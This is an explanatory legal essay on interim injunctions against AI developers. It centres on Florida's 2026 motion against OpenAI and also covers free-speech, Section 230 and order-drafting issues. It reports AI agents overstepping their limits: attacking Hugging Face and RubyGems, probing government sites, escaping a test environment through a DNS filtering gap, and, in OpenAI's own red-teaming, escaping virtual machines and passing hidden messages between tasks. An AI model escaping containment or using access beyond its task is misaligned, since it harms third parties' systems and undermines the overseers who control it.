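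Government agencies usually face the same test. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court applied it to a labour agency's request for an interim order because Congress had not clearly provided otherwise. Congress wrote a different test for the FTC in Section 13(b), which requires the judge to weigh the equities and the FTC's likelihood of success but does not mention irreparable harm.

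In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order may not last once both sides have argued. On 2 September 2025, the estate of the wrestler Hulk Hogan asked a federal court in Tampa for an order against the radio host Bubba the Love Sponge Clem. The court granted it two days later, without notice to Clem. The judge refused to extend the restraint later that month (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025).

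### Florida's version

A plaintiff seeking an order before trial in Florida's state courts must show that it is substantially likely to succeed, that irreparable harm is likely, that money would not be an adequate remedy, and that the order would serve the public interest. The judge must make factual findings on each requirement. Judges can weigh hardship to the defendant as part of the public interest, though it is not a separate requirement.

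The test is much easier to meet when the state enforces a statute that provides for injunctions. Florida courts then generally presume irreparable harm, reasoning that the legislature has already decided that violations hurt the public. The Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, for example, lets the attorney general seek an injunction against anyone who has broken, is breaking or is likely to break it. A judge can also excuse the state from posting security, the money that private applicants normally put up in case the order turns out to be wrong.

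The presumption covers only harm from violations of the statute, so the state can't use it for every danger it associates with the company. The state must still show that it will probably prove a violation.

### How Florida's case reached the judge

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while the chatbot assisted mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and made children dependent on it. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), by the US privacy group EPIC, adds dangerous medical advice to the alleged harms. The ten counts include breaches of the trade practices act, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according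 to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida also wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court. In July, Florida called OpenAI's grounds for the move "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the litigation (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). The state had anticipated this fight in its complaint, which disclaims any federal claim and cites federal statutes only as evidence of public policy and proper standards. A federal judge in Fort Pierce sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 14 September 2026).

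Moving the case to federal court and back took most of the summer, but the return to state court probably helped Florida, because a state judge can presume irreparable harm. In federal court, OpenAI could have cited *Starbucks* to argue that a state must prove such harm like any other plaintiff.

Uthmeier filed his motion for a temporary injunction two weeks later, on 28 September. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* summarises it as seeking to block new models that lack third-party guardrails and stop OpenAI offering ChatGPT to minors. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) sets out the full list of requests, which is longer. To comply with them all, OpenAI would have to make changes ranging from new advertising copy to a different research programme.

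| What Florida wants | What OpenAI would probably have to change |
|---|---|
| No new models without independent safety guardrails | Its research programme, and who approves it |
| No minors in Florida using ChatGPT | Age checks, and some way to tell who is in Florida |
| No data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards | Sign-up and data storage |
| No misrepresentation of ChatGPT's safety, reliability or accuracy | Advertising and public statements |
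| Less human-like behaviour, including first-person language | System instructions, and possibly the model's training |
| No prolonging of conversations to keep users engaged | System instructions and features that invite another message |

*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said outside court that the company wanted to work with states on rules for the whole AI industry, "not just one company". Companies cannot normally excuse a violation by showing that their competitors do the same. But Pusateri's point is relevant to the public interest, because an order against OpenAI alone could let rivals whose models are no safer take the lead.

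The judge had not ruled on the motion in case 26000295GCAXMX by mid-November 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) listed it as under deliberation.

### The case for protecting minors

The half of Florida's motion about children is easier to prove because the evidence concerns a product they use now. To prove deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements would probably mislead a reasonable consumer. It has posts in which OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and advertisements that promoted the chatbot for help with farming, car repairs and health without disclosing that it makes mistakes. If the state can also show that ChatGPT regularly gives teenagers dangerous answers, it has a good chance of proving that the assurances were misleading.

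A correction would cure a misleading advertisement, so to keep minors off ChatGPT, Florida needs to show that offering it to them causes substantial injury and is therefore unfair. The trade practices act does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, so OpenAI can argue that the state's most serious allegations, about suicides and shootings, belong in negligence or product liability, where the state has no presumption of irreparable harm. The state can reply that it is seeking to prevent an unfair practice, not to recover compensation for anyone's injury. That seems the better reading for a public enforcement case, but the exception still gives OpenAI a serious argument on likelihood of success.

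The request about data from children under 13 rests on the clearest legal standard. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get parental consent before knowingly collecting personal information from these children. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in the state. OpenAI's terms do not allow children that young to use ChatGPT, so the company will probably say it does not know which users are under 13. The state will need evidence that OpenAI did know, such as conversations in which users gave their age or school year.

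Some of the evidence on safeguards looks old. Florida quotes a researcher's reaction to testing ChatGPT's protections for minors: "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails." The remark appears to come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group whose staff posed as 13-year-olds in 2025. The group reported that more than half of about 1,200 answers were harmful. OpenAI has since changed its models and added parental controls. The old results help show that earlier assurances were false, but an interim order is meant to prevent harm in the coming months. New tests of the current version, using accounts registered to teenagers, would help the state more than quotations.

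Causation is also hard to prove. Chat logs can show exactly what ChatGPT wrote to someone before a suicide, which is better evidence than most product cases offer, but not what the person would have done without it. The state must also connect the harm to whatever it wants the judge to restrain. Apple failed on that point in 2012, when it tried to keep Samsung's Galaxy Nexus phone off the market before trial. An appeals court overturned the order Apple had won because Apple had not shown that people bought the phone because of the disputed search feature. Likewise, evidence that ChatGPT gave a teenager instructions for self-harm supports an order about self-harm but gives little support for one that stops ChatGPT from using the word "I".

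OpenAI can also point to delay. In *Wreal v. Amazon* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers Florida refused an interim order to a company that had waited five months, without a good explanation, to ask for one. Florida made its main allegations about children on 1 June but did not file its motion for almost four months. The dispute over which court should hear the case explains most of the gap, and a judge may be reluctant to let children suffer because a state was slow. Still, the state would have looked more convincing if it had filed the motion with the complaint.

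If the state proves a probable violation, the remaining elements mostly favour it. Money cannot repair a child's death, and tighter rules on young children's data and more careful advertising would burden OpenAI relatively little. Excluding every minor is a bigger step. OpenAI would have to check adults' ages too and would wrongly lock some adults out, while teenagers would lose a tool that many use for schoolwork. OpenAI would also raise free-speech defences, especially against the request about first-person language. A judge who accepted most of Florida's evidence might reasonably order the data and advertising changes, add specific protections for teenagers, and wait until trial to decide whether to ban minors completely.

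### The case against future models

Florida bases the other half of its motion mainly on incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Florida also cites an attack on the software distribution service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites, and unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. It adds a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by models.

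These incidents make the danger much less hypothetical than it would have been a year earlier, but Walker and Lotz note that most of the cases investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports that agents found keys for accessing government data at the US Department of Education but gathered only public information. In another case, agents reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

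Florida also uses OpenAI's own statements, which courts generally allow as evidence against the party that made them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, disclosed early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under its own safety framework. Altman has called for a slowdown. Uthmeier's lawyers conclude in the motion that OpenAI and Altman have publicly endorsed the injunction and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

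OpenAI can believe that its whole industry should slow down without conceding that its own research breaks Florida law. If it wanted these restrictions, it could sign a consent decree. Its statements do make it harder for the company to dismiss the risk as science fiction, and a judge can give them considerable weight on that point.

The larger difficulty is that the trade practices act covers conduct in "trade or commerce", meaning activities such as advertising, offering and supplying goods or services. Training a model that nobody can yet buy does not fit this well, particularly when it happens outside Florida. The state could say that OpenAI misleads Floridians about how safely it conducts its research, but the natural remedy would again be a correction. Public nuisance might fit better, since an agent that breaks into other people's systems can harm people who never used ChatGPT. Florida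 would then need to show a threat to its own public, but its best-documented examples come from elsewhere.

If the statute does not reach training, Florida loses the presumption and has to prove that irreparable harm is likely before trial. This is difficult for any catastrophe that is improbable but extremely serious. Judge Richard Posner offered a different way of weighing such risks in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). Under his formula, a judge should grant an interim order if

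P × H(claimant) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

where P is the claimant's probability of winning at trial, H(claimant) is the irreparable harm from a refusal, and H(defendant) is the irreparable harm from an order.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Florida has a 20% chance of winning and a halt would cost OpenAI $1 billion. The order is justified if refusing it would cost the public more than $4 billion on average. A 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster meets this test, since its average cost is $10 billion. The same request would fail under *Winter*, which requires the harm to be likely.

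Posner's approach makes more sense for catastrophic risk, but it depends on numbers that nobody can estimate well. A claimant could justify almost any order by imagining a large enough disaster, and a developer could answer with equally large estimates of the cures its next model might find. Requiring proof that harm is likely protects defendants from that kind of argument, but it also means the public may have to wait for a serious incident before a court will act. That is a good reason for legislators to write a specific test for AI instead of relying on the general one.

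On the current evidence, Florida will probably not get an order halting new models. It would have a better chance with a narrower order, such as one requiring OpenAI to report incidents to the court or to give notice before starting a large training run. Either requirement would burden OpenAI far less than a halt, so the judge would have less hardship to weigh against an uncertain harm.

### What OpenAI's training pause does to the urgency

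OpenAI announced on Friday 25 September that it had paused training of its latest models. According to Condon, the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing its agents' behaviour on government websites. The pause came before Uthmeier filed his motion the following Monday, although it can look like a reaction because a company spokesperson mentioned it again after the filing.

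It was also the second pause in three months. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI then restarted some of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. On 20 September another agent escaped its restricted test environment. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough.

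The agent in the September incident was supposed to be retrieving information, but it used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to reach a public chatbot outside the test environment. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human team received it within another three, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The side opposing an order can cite how quickly the monitoring worked, and the side seeking one can cite the fact that the agent had already got out.

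A defendant who stops the disputed conduct will often argue that the judge has nothing left to decide. US courts are suspicious of this argument because accepting it could let a company stop when sued, have the case dismissed and start again. Under the voluntary cessation rule, the case continues unless the defendant makes it absolutely clear that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. The Supreme Court stated the rule in roughly those terms in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a case about a company that had discharged mercury into a river.

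OpenAI could not have met that standard in September. It planned to resume once it was confident in its safeguards, and it expected to "hit pause" again.

Keeping a case alive is easier than winning an injunction. In *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953), the government sued because a man sat on the boards of competing companies, and he resigned. The Supreme Court held that the case was not moot but upheld the trial judge's refusal to issue an injunction, because the government had not shown a "cognizable danger" of a repeat violation. Gorsuch later used that phrase in the Toyota recall case. To assess the danger, judges consider whether the defendant sincerely means to comply, whether it has effectively stopped the conduct, and how serious the past violations were.

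While the pause lasted, it weakened Florida's claim that it needed an order immediately. OpenAI was not training the models that worried the state, so the judge could wait. An order to keep the pause in place would also have been relatively modest, because it would have preserved the existing situation, as interim orders traditionally do.

The pause ended within a month. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). No outside body had to approve the decision. OpenAI can no longer rely on the pause to show that an order is unnecessary, and the state now has an example of how quickly a voluntary commitment can end. But a halt would now interrupt work in progress and cost the company more.

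OpenAI also has better evidence of its precautions than it had in September. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI describes moving training into an offline environment and setting its strongest models to attack the defences. Those models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (isolated simulated computers), reach the internet by unexpected routes, and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The exercise was meant to find such flaws, and OpenAI deserves some credit for running it. But OpenAI had also upgraded its security after July, and an agent escaped anyway. A judge would have good reason to ask for an independent test before accepting that the latest measures are enough.

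None of this affects the claims about minors. The September pause covered only OpenAI's internal research, and ChatGPT and the company's public API kept running throughout, as 北京商报 reported. Children in Florida could use the same product on the day of the motion as the week before.

### How other requests compare

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, while its training was still paused. Their request about self-improving models (models that help build better versions of themselves) is more speculative than most of Florida's motion, because the harm depends on what a future model can do and on whether OpenAI's safeguards fail. As public enforcers, the states may benefit from presumptions like Florida's, though the rules vary. If they want an interim order, they should probably ask a judge to regulate something OpenAI is doing now, such as letting agents run its experiments without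 adequate monitoring.

The nonprofits that sued five leading developers on 12 November avoid one of Florida's problems, because an order binding all five would not simply favour one American company over another, although developers abroad could still benefit. The nonprofits are worse off in other respects. If a government shows that it will probably prove a breach of a law that provides for injunctions, California courts presume that the public interest favours an order, but they do not presume this for private groups.

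The nonprofits would also have trouble with the harm element. Diverting resources to counter the developers may let them sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but that is a financial loss, and courts usually treat financial losses as repairable. The nonprofits could answer that this law doesn't allow damages, so they could never recover the money. Even then, their own expenses would be a weak reason to halt the development of the most advanced models, so they would need to persuade the judge to weigh the danger to everyone else.

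Private applicants in California must also post security before a preliminary injunction takes effect. The security is meant to cover the defendants' losses if the court later decides it should not have granted the order. It could be prohibitively expensive for a halt at five companies that spend billions of dollars on research, because few nonprofits could raise even a small fraction of the likely losses.

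In the song-lyrics case against Anthropic, the publishers also failed to prove the harm needed for an order before trial, even though the conduct had already happened. They were concerned partly about the market for licensing lyrics for AI training, and a court can award lost licence fees after the trial. Rights-holders will often face this problem because they sell permission for a price.

The woman who got her former boyfriend's ChatGPT account locked in April had a request much better suited to an order before trial. She could identify the man and his account, and she alleged ongoing harassment. Money would not have protected her from more of it. The lock affected one user, cost OpenAI almost nothing, and was to last only until a hearing on 6 May. A judge could therefore grant it without deciding whether ChatGPT was defective or OpenAI was responsible for what the man did.

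Pennsylvania's request for an injunction against a chatbot that claimed to be a psychiatrist falls somewhere between that case and Florida's. A conversation where the chatbot claims to hold a medical licence is direct evidence of what the state wants to stop, and the state does not have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular suicide. Pennsylvania's courts have also treated a breach of a statute as irreparable harm in itself since a 1947 case brought by the state's utility regulator. The company could comply by preventing its characters from claiming medical credentials, without withdrawing the rest of the service. The main dispute would probably be whether a fictional character's claim amounts to practising medicine without a licence, or whether users understand it as part of the story. No court appears to have ruled on the request yet.

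## Answering free-speech and immunity defences

AI companies can challenge an order that restricts a chatbot or image generator with two defences that a carmaker rarely needs, even if the claimant has good evidence of harm. The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from restricting speech without strong reasons. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what other people post.

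### Why an order against a chatbot involves speech

The First Amendment limits courts as well as legislatures. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court applied it to a libel award in a private lawsuit because a state court had used state law to punish what a newspaper printed. An injunction is government action for the same reason.

AI companies argue first that their models' output is speech. Courts protect the words in books, songs and games even when someone is harmed by acting on them. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, relies on a case in which two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that an encyclopaedia had identified as safe. A federal appeals court rejected their suit against the publisher, reasoning that product liability covers a book's paper and print but not its ideas. Other courts used similar reasoning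 to dismiss suits over suicides that parents blamed on Dungeons & Dragons and an Ozzy Osbourne song. Tone writes for FIRE, a free-speech group, and would extend the same protection to most of what chatbots write.

The companies also rely on their users' right to receive information. TLPC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a court brief that chatbot output is not speech because software generates it statistically, without human intent. Relying on users' rights avoids this weakness in the first argument, because a reader's right to see a text doesn't obviously depend on its author's intent, or on whether it has an author.

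Injunctions raise a further problem because they can be prior restraints, orders that bar speech in advance. Unlike damages, which a court awards after finding the speech unlawful, an interim order can silence someone who later wins. The Supreme Court therefore applies a heavy presumption against prior restraints. In 1971 the US government failed to overcome that presumption when it tried to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

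The rule is looser after a trial. A judge can usually ban speech that a court has already found unlawful, such as a particular obscene book. This is hard to apply to AI because a model generates a new answer each time. The judge has to ban a category of answers that nobody has seen yet, and some of them may be lawful.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal court in Florida considered these arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a boy's suicide and Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, wanted the court to order changes to how the chatbots worked, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

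In May 2025 Conway held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, WUFT (2025) reported. But she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbots' output was speech, and she left open how much protection it would deserve if it was. The company had compared its chatbots with other protected media, and Courthouse News quotes her reply that the decision depended on "how" they were similar.

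Conway also limited her ruling that Character.AI was a product to claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, and excluded claims about the ideas expressed in it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman disputes both parts of the ruling. He considers it obvious that words strung together are speech. He also calls the distinction between defects and expression illusory, because nobody can discuss what is wrong with the app without discussing what it does.

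Goldman is probably right that output is speech. If it were not, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise it. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warned that officials could dictate what chatbots output about gender or marriage. Goldman's second objection goes too far. An app's lack of an age check does not depend on what its characters discuss, although the harm does.

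The company had no automatic right to appeal against Conway's refusal to dismiss the case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes. The parties settled in January 2026, which left the question without a definitive answer, according to Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026).

Claimants can still reply, as Conway did, that it is too early to decide whether output is speech. That reply can save a lawsuit from dismissal, but it is much less useful for getting an interim order, whether to close a product, remove a feature or exclude children. An applicant for such an order must show that they will probably win, and the side that wants to restrict speech normally has to justify the restriction.

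### Shutting a whole product down

The broadest orders raise the most serious free-speech problem. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), officials used a public-nuisance law to close a Minneapolis newspaper that had published scandalous attacks on them. The Supreme Court held that the order was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it suppressed future issues on the basis of past ones. A state that used nuisance law to close a chatbot over its answers would be doing something similar.

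The claimant's best reply is that the order targets conduct. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop because prostitution was taking place there. The closure had nothing to do with the books, and the owner could sell them elsewhere. In 2025 the court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but accepted that stopping China from collecting Americans' data was a good reason for the law and unrelated to the videos.

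The strength of a free-speech defence therefore depends heavily on the reason for the shutdown. A judge could more easily close a chatbot for leaking users' medical records than for giving bad medical advice. Shutting down AI agents that break into other companies' computers also raises fewer speech problems. Even Tone accepts that ordinary injury law covers damage like that from OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Florida's request to halt new OpenAI models faces many difficulties, but free speech may be a smaller obstacle to it than to the state's request to stop ChatGPT using first-person language.

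A claimant could instead argue that the chatbot produces content the First Amendment doesn't protect. That might justify an order against the content, but it would not justify a shutdown, because the same chatbot also writes millions of lawful responses, such as recipes and cover letters.

### Removing one feature

An order against a single feature can target unprotected content much more closely. AEI explains that the First Amendment does not protect defamation, incitement, true threats or obscenity. It also does not protect sexual images of real children. A nudification tool is therefore an easier target than a general chatbot.

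*X.AI v. Ellison* concerns such a tool, but the company is suing to block a state law. Minnesota's law prohibits website and software operators from letting users make realistic images that add an "intimate part" to a photograph of an identifiable person. Three women told legislators that a man they trusted had made sexual images of them and dozens of others. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and that xAI says they are liable even if they neither knew about nor intended the image.

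xAI argues that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers too much of it. The company objects that "intimate part" includes areas people routinely show in public, as Fortune reported. A realistic edited picture of a politician in swimming trunks might be illegal, for example, even if it was political satire.

The state replies that it is regulating a tool. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) borrows a comparison with lock picks, whose sale is not speech even if burglars use them to break into bookshops. It also cites a 2001 decision that upheld an order against posting software for unlocking DVDs. The comparison is only partly convincing, because whether an image breaks Minnesota's law depends on what it depicts. The state's argument that many of the images are obscene or show real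 children is stronger. xAI's own rules prohibit sexual images of real people made without consent, so the company would struggle to explain why it needs to produce them.

The trial judge, Donovan Frank, refused xAI a temporary restraining order against Minnesota's AI nudification ban on 31 July 2026, the day before the law took effect, and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He did not decide the free-speech dispute. xAI had sued almost three months after the governor signed the law. Frank thought a company that genuinely feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest "steeply" favoured the state. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss xAI's likelihood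 of success.

Frank later refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, 2026). The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, overruled him on 2 October and put the law on hold while the appeal continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Carmenaty, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*, 2026).

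In February the same appeals court had refused to block Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes because the challenger had waited 16 months (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). The judges may have thought three months was a reasonable delay, or that xAI had a strong speech claim. The October order gave no reasons, so it is weak evidence of a victory for AI speech, though lawyers will probably cite it as one.

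The Seventh Circuit did give reasons in another case about AI images, *United States v. Anderegg*, decided on 25 August 2026. A Wisconsin man had modified the image model Stable Diffusion to create thousands of realistic sexual images of children. The court unanimously held that the First Amendment protects possessing such images at home if they do not depict a particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*. The court relied on Supreme Court precedents about obscene material in the home and computer-generated images. One judge agreed that precedent required the result but said new guidance from the Supreme Court would help, Mealey's reported.

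The *Anderegg* ruling probably does little to help the provider of a hosted image generator, because the provider sends each image to a customer, which looks more like distribution than private possession. The government can also ban obscene images of fictional children, as the Eighth Circuit said in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a 2025 case about anime. A nudification tool, moreover, starts with a photograph of a real person.

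Dangerous text is harder to separate from protected speech. Chemistry books contain general information about explosives, but someone who coaches a robber through a specific bank robbery may be taking part in the crime. The same distinction arises in a lawsuit against OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and says the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). An order that barred a chatbot from helping users who have stated a plan to kill would be easier to defend than one that barred it from discussing weapons at all.

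### Keeping minors out

Children have First Amendment rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. An AI company would cite *Brown* against an order excluding all teenagers from its product, because most of what they would lose, such as help with chemistry homework, is lawful for them to read.

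States can cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check ages, because minors had no right to see that material and adults could still get it after the check. The decision came a month after *Garcia*, and it means that Goldman's claim that the government could never require age checks online no longer holds. It would support an order barring children from sexual role-play, but gives much less support to one barring them from a general-purpose chatbot.

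A claimant can also describe the order as a change to the product's design. Courts have split on that argument in social media cases. A federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against features that platforms know are harmful, finding that it restricted too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law, *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*, 2025). But in March 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned large parts of an injunction against California's design rules for services that children use (Bloomberg Law, *NetChoice’s Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock*, 2026). The Supreme Court has also let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent during a legal challenge (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025).

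The First Amendment gives judges another reason to prefer specific protections to total exclusion. Requiring an age check and a way to report harmful chats would leave teenagers free to discuss almost any subject. A ban on romantic role-play with children would restrict more speech, but the state could defend it with evidence about that activity. A company can also agree to broader limits in a settlement. Character.AI's decision to stop minors' open-ended chats raised no First Amendment problem because it was voluntary.

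### Section 230 and generated text

Under Section 230, a court cannot treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". A restaurant owner who objects to a false online review therefore has to sue the reviewer, not the website. Section 230 can block injunctions as well as damages. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), California's Supreme Court overturned an order requiring Yelp to remove reviews a lower court had found defamatory, and the lead opinion relied on Section 230.

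The dispute over AI is about who provides the text. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it. A user types a question, but the company's model composes the answer, so the company seems at least partly responsible. Gorsuch, who decided the Toyota recall case before joining the Supreme Court, suggested at a hearing in 2023 that the law would not protect poetry or polemics written by AI. The statute's two main authors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said it does not cover generative AI.

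Companies have a stronger claim to immunity when a model mostly repeats someone else's words. Courts have given search engines immunity for the short extracts they show from other websites, and a chatbot that quotes a web page does much the same thing. Courts often ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. A chatbot does so when it invents an accusation, but may not when it accurately quotes a libellous article. With a nudification tool, the user supplies a clothed photograph and an instruction, and the model adds the naked body. That addition makes the image unlawful, so immunity seems unlikely.

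Claims about design avoid some of this dispute. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a driver's speed, because their claim did not depend on anything a user had posted. A court could rely on similar reasoning to order age checks.

Using both defences at once is also risky for a company, because calling the output its own speech weakens its claim that someone else provided the information. xAI describes Grok's output as images and videos "that users create", and Minnesota cites those words to argue that xAI has no speech of its own to defend. A company can avoid saying who the speaker is by relying on users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did. No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot composes.

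### How European courts weigh expression

European law also protects the right to give and receive information, but courts weigh it more openly against other rights, such as privacy. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a restriction must have a legal basis, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints with particular care but, unlike American courts, does not presume them invalid. The Amsterdam court could therefore order that Grok stop producing certain sexual images without having to overcome such a presumption.

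A European state can violate someone's rights by doing too little to protect them. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), a stranger had posted a sexual advertisement in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the authorities no way to make the website's provider identify the culprit. The European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life. A person whose likeness has been used to make a fake nude with an image generator can use that reasoning to argue that a court must give them an effective remedy.

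Broad shutdowns are still legally risky in Europe. In *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court had blocked all of Google Sites to reach a single website, and the European Court of Human Rights found that this violated free expression. A judge who closed an entire chatbot because of one removable feature could face the same objection.

Online immunity is also weaker in the EU than under Section 230. The Digital Services Act protects hosting services from liability for users' content in many circumstances, but it expressly lets courts order those services to end or prevent an infringement. A claimant seeking an injunction may therefore not need to settle whether the user or the company created the output.

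## Writing an order that can be obeyed and enforced

A claimant who has found a legal basis, proved the need for an order and answered the free-speech defences must still propose the order's wording to the judge. The wording determines what the company must change and whether a court can later punish it for failing to do so.

### The specificity rule

Rule 65(d) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires every injunction to describe "in reasonable detail" what the defendant must do or stop doing. The order itself must contain this description, so a judge can't simply forbid "the practices alleged in the complaint". Florida's state courts have almost the same rule.

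The rule exists because disobeying an injunction is contempt of court, which a judge can punish with heavy fines or even jail. People need to know in advance what counts as disobedience. In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967), a judge had ordered a dockworkers' union to comply with an arbitrator's award, which interpreted a contract but contained no instructions. The union's lawyer asked what the order meant in practice, and the judge would not explain. After a work stoppage, the judge fined the union $100,000 a day. The Supreme Court threw out the order because nobody could tell what it required.

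The closest precedent for AI is *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), from the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory where an employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, exposing the personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a data-security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information. The court assumed that LabMD's security had been poor enough to break the law, but still struck down the order.

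The court explained the problem by imagining a contempt hearing. The FTC's expert testifies that any reasonable security programme would include a particular safeguard, and LabMD's expert disagrees. The order doesn't mention the safeguard, so the judge has no basis for finding contempt. A judge who sided with the FTC anyway would be adding a requirement to the order after the alleged breach, and after enough of these hearings the court would be managing the company's security.

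An order to "make the model safe" would fail in the same way, and probably sooner, because data security has widely accepted practices such as encryption. If a chatbot refuses to discuss overdoses with anyone, one expert might call it safe, while another might point out that it would refuse to help a parent whose toddler has just swallowed some pills. Jess Asato's demand for "permanent safeguards" in Grok has the same problem. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports her narrower aim of stopping Grok from making sexualised images of her. That is much easier to turn into an order because it concerns one person and one type of image.

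A judge can specify either the methods a company must use or the result it must prevent. After *LabMD*, the FTC began listing particular safeguards in its data-security orders, such as staff training and access controls. Such a list is easy to check, but it goes out of date, and a company can comply with every item while its product continues to cause harm. For AI, it usually makes more sense to define the forbidden result and let the company choose how to prevent it.

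An order can also be too precise, because a company can look for whatever it leaves out. In *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949), an employer under a general order to obey wage law had devised new ways to underpay its staff. The Supreme Court held that the order's failure to list those schemes did not excuse the employer. A judge can therefore justify broader wording against a company that has already evaded its duties.

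### How wide to make the order

US judges are supposed to make an injunction no more burdensome than the claimant's protection requires. They can choose from a range of scopes.

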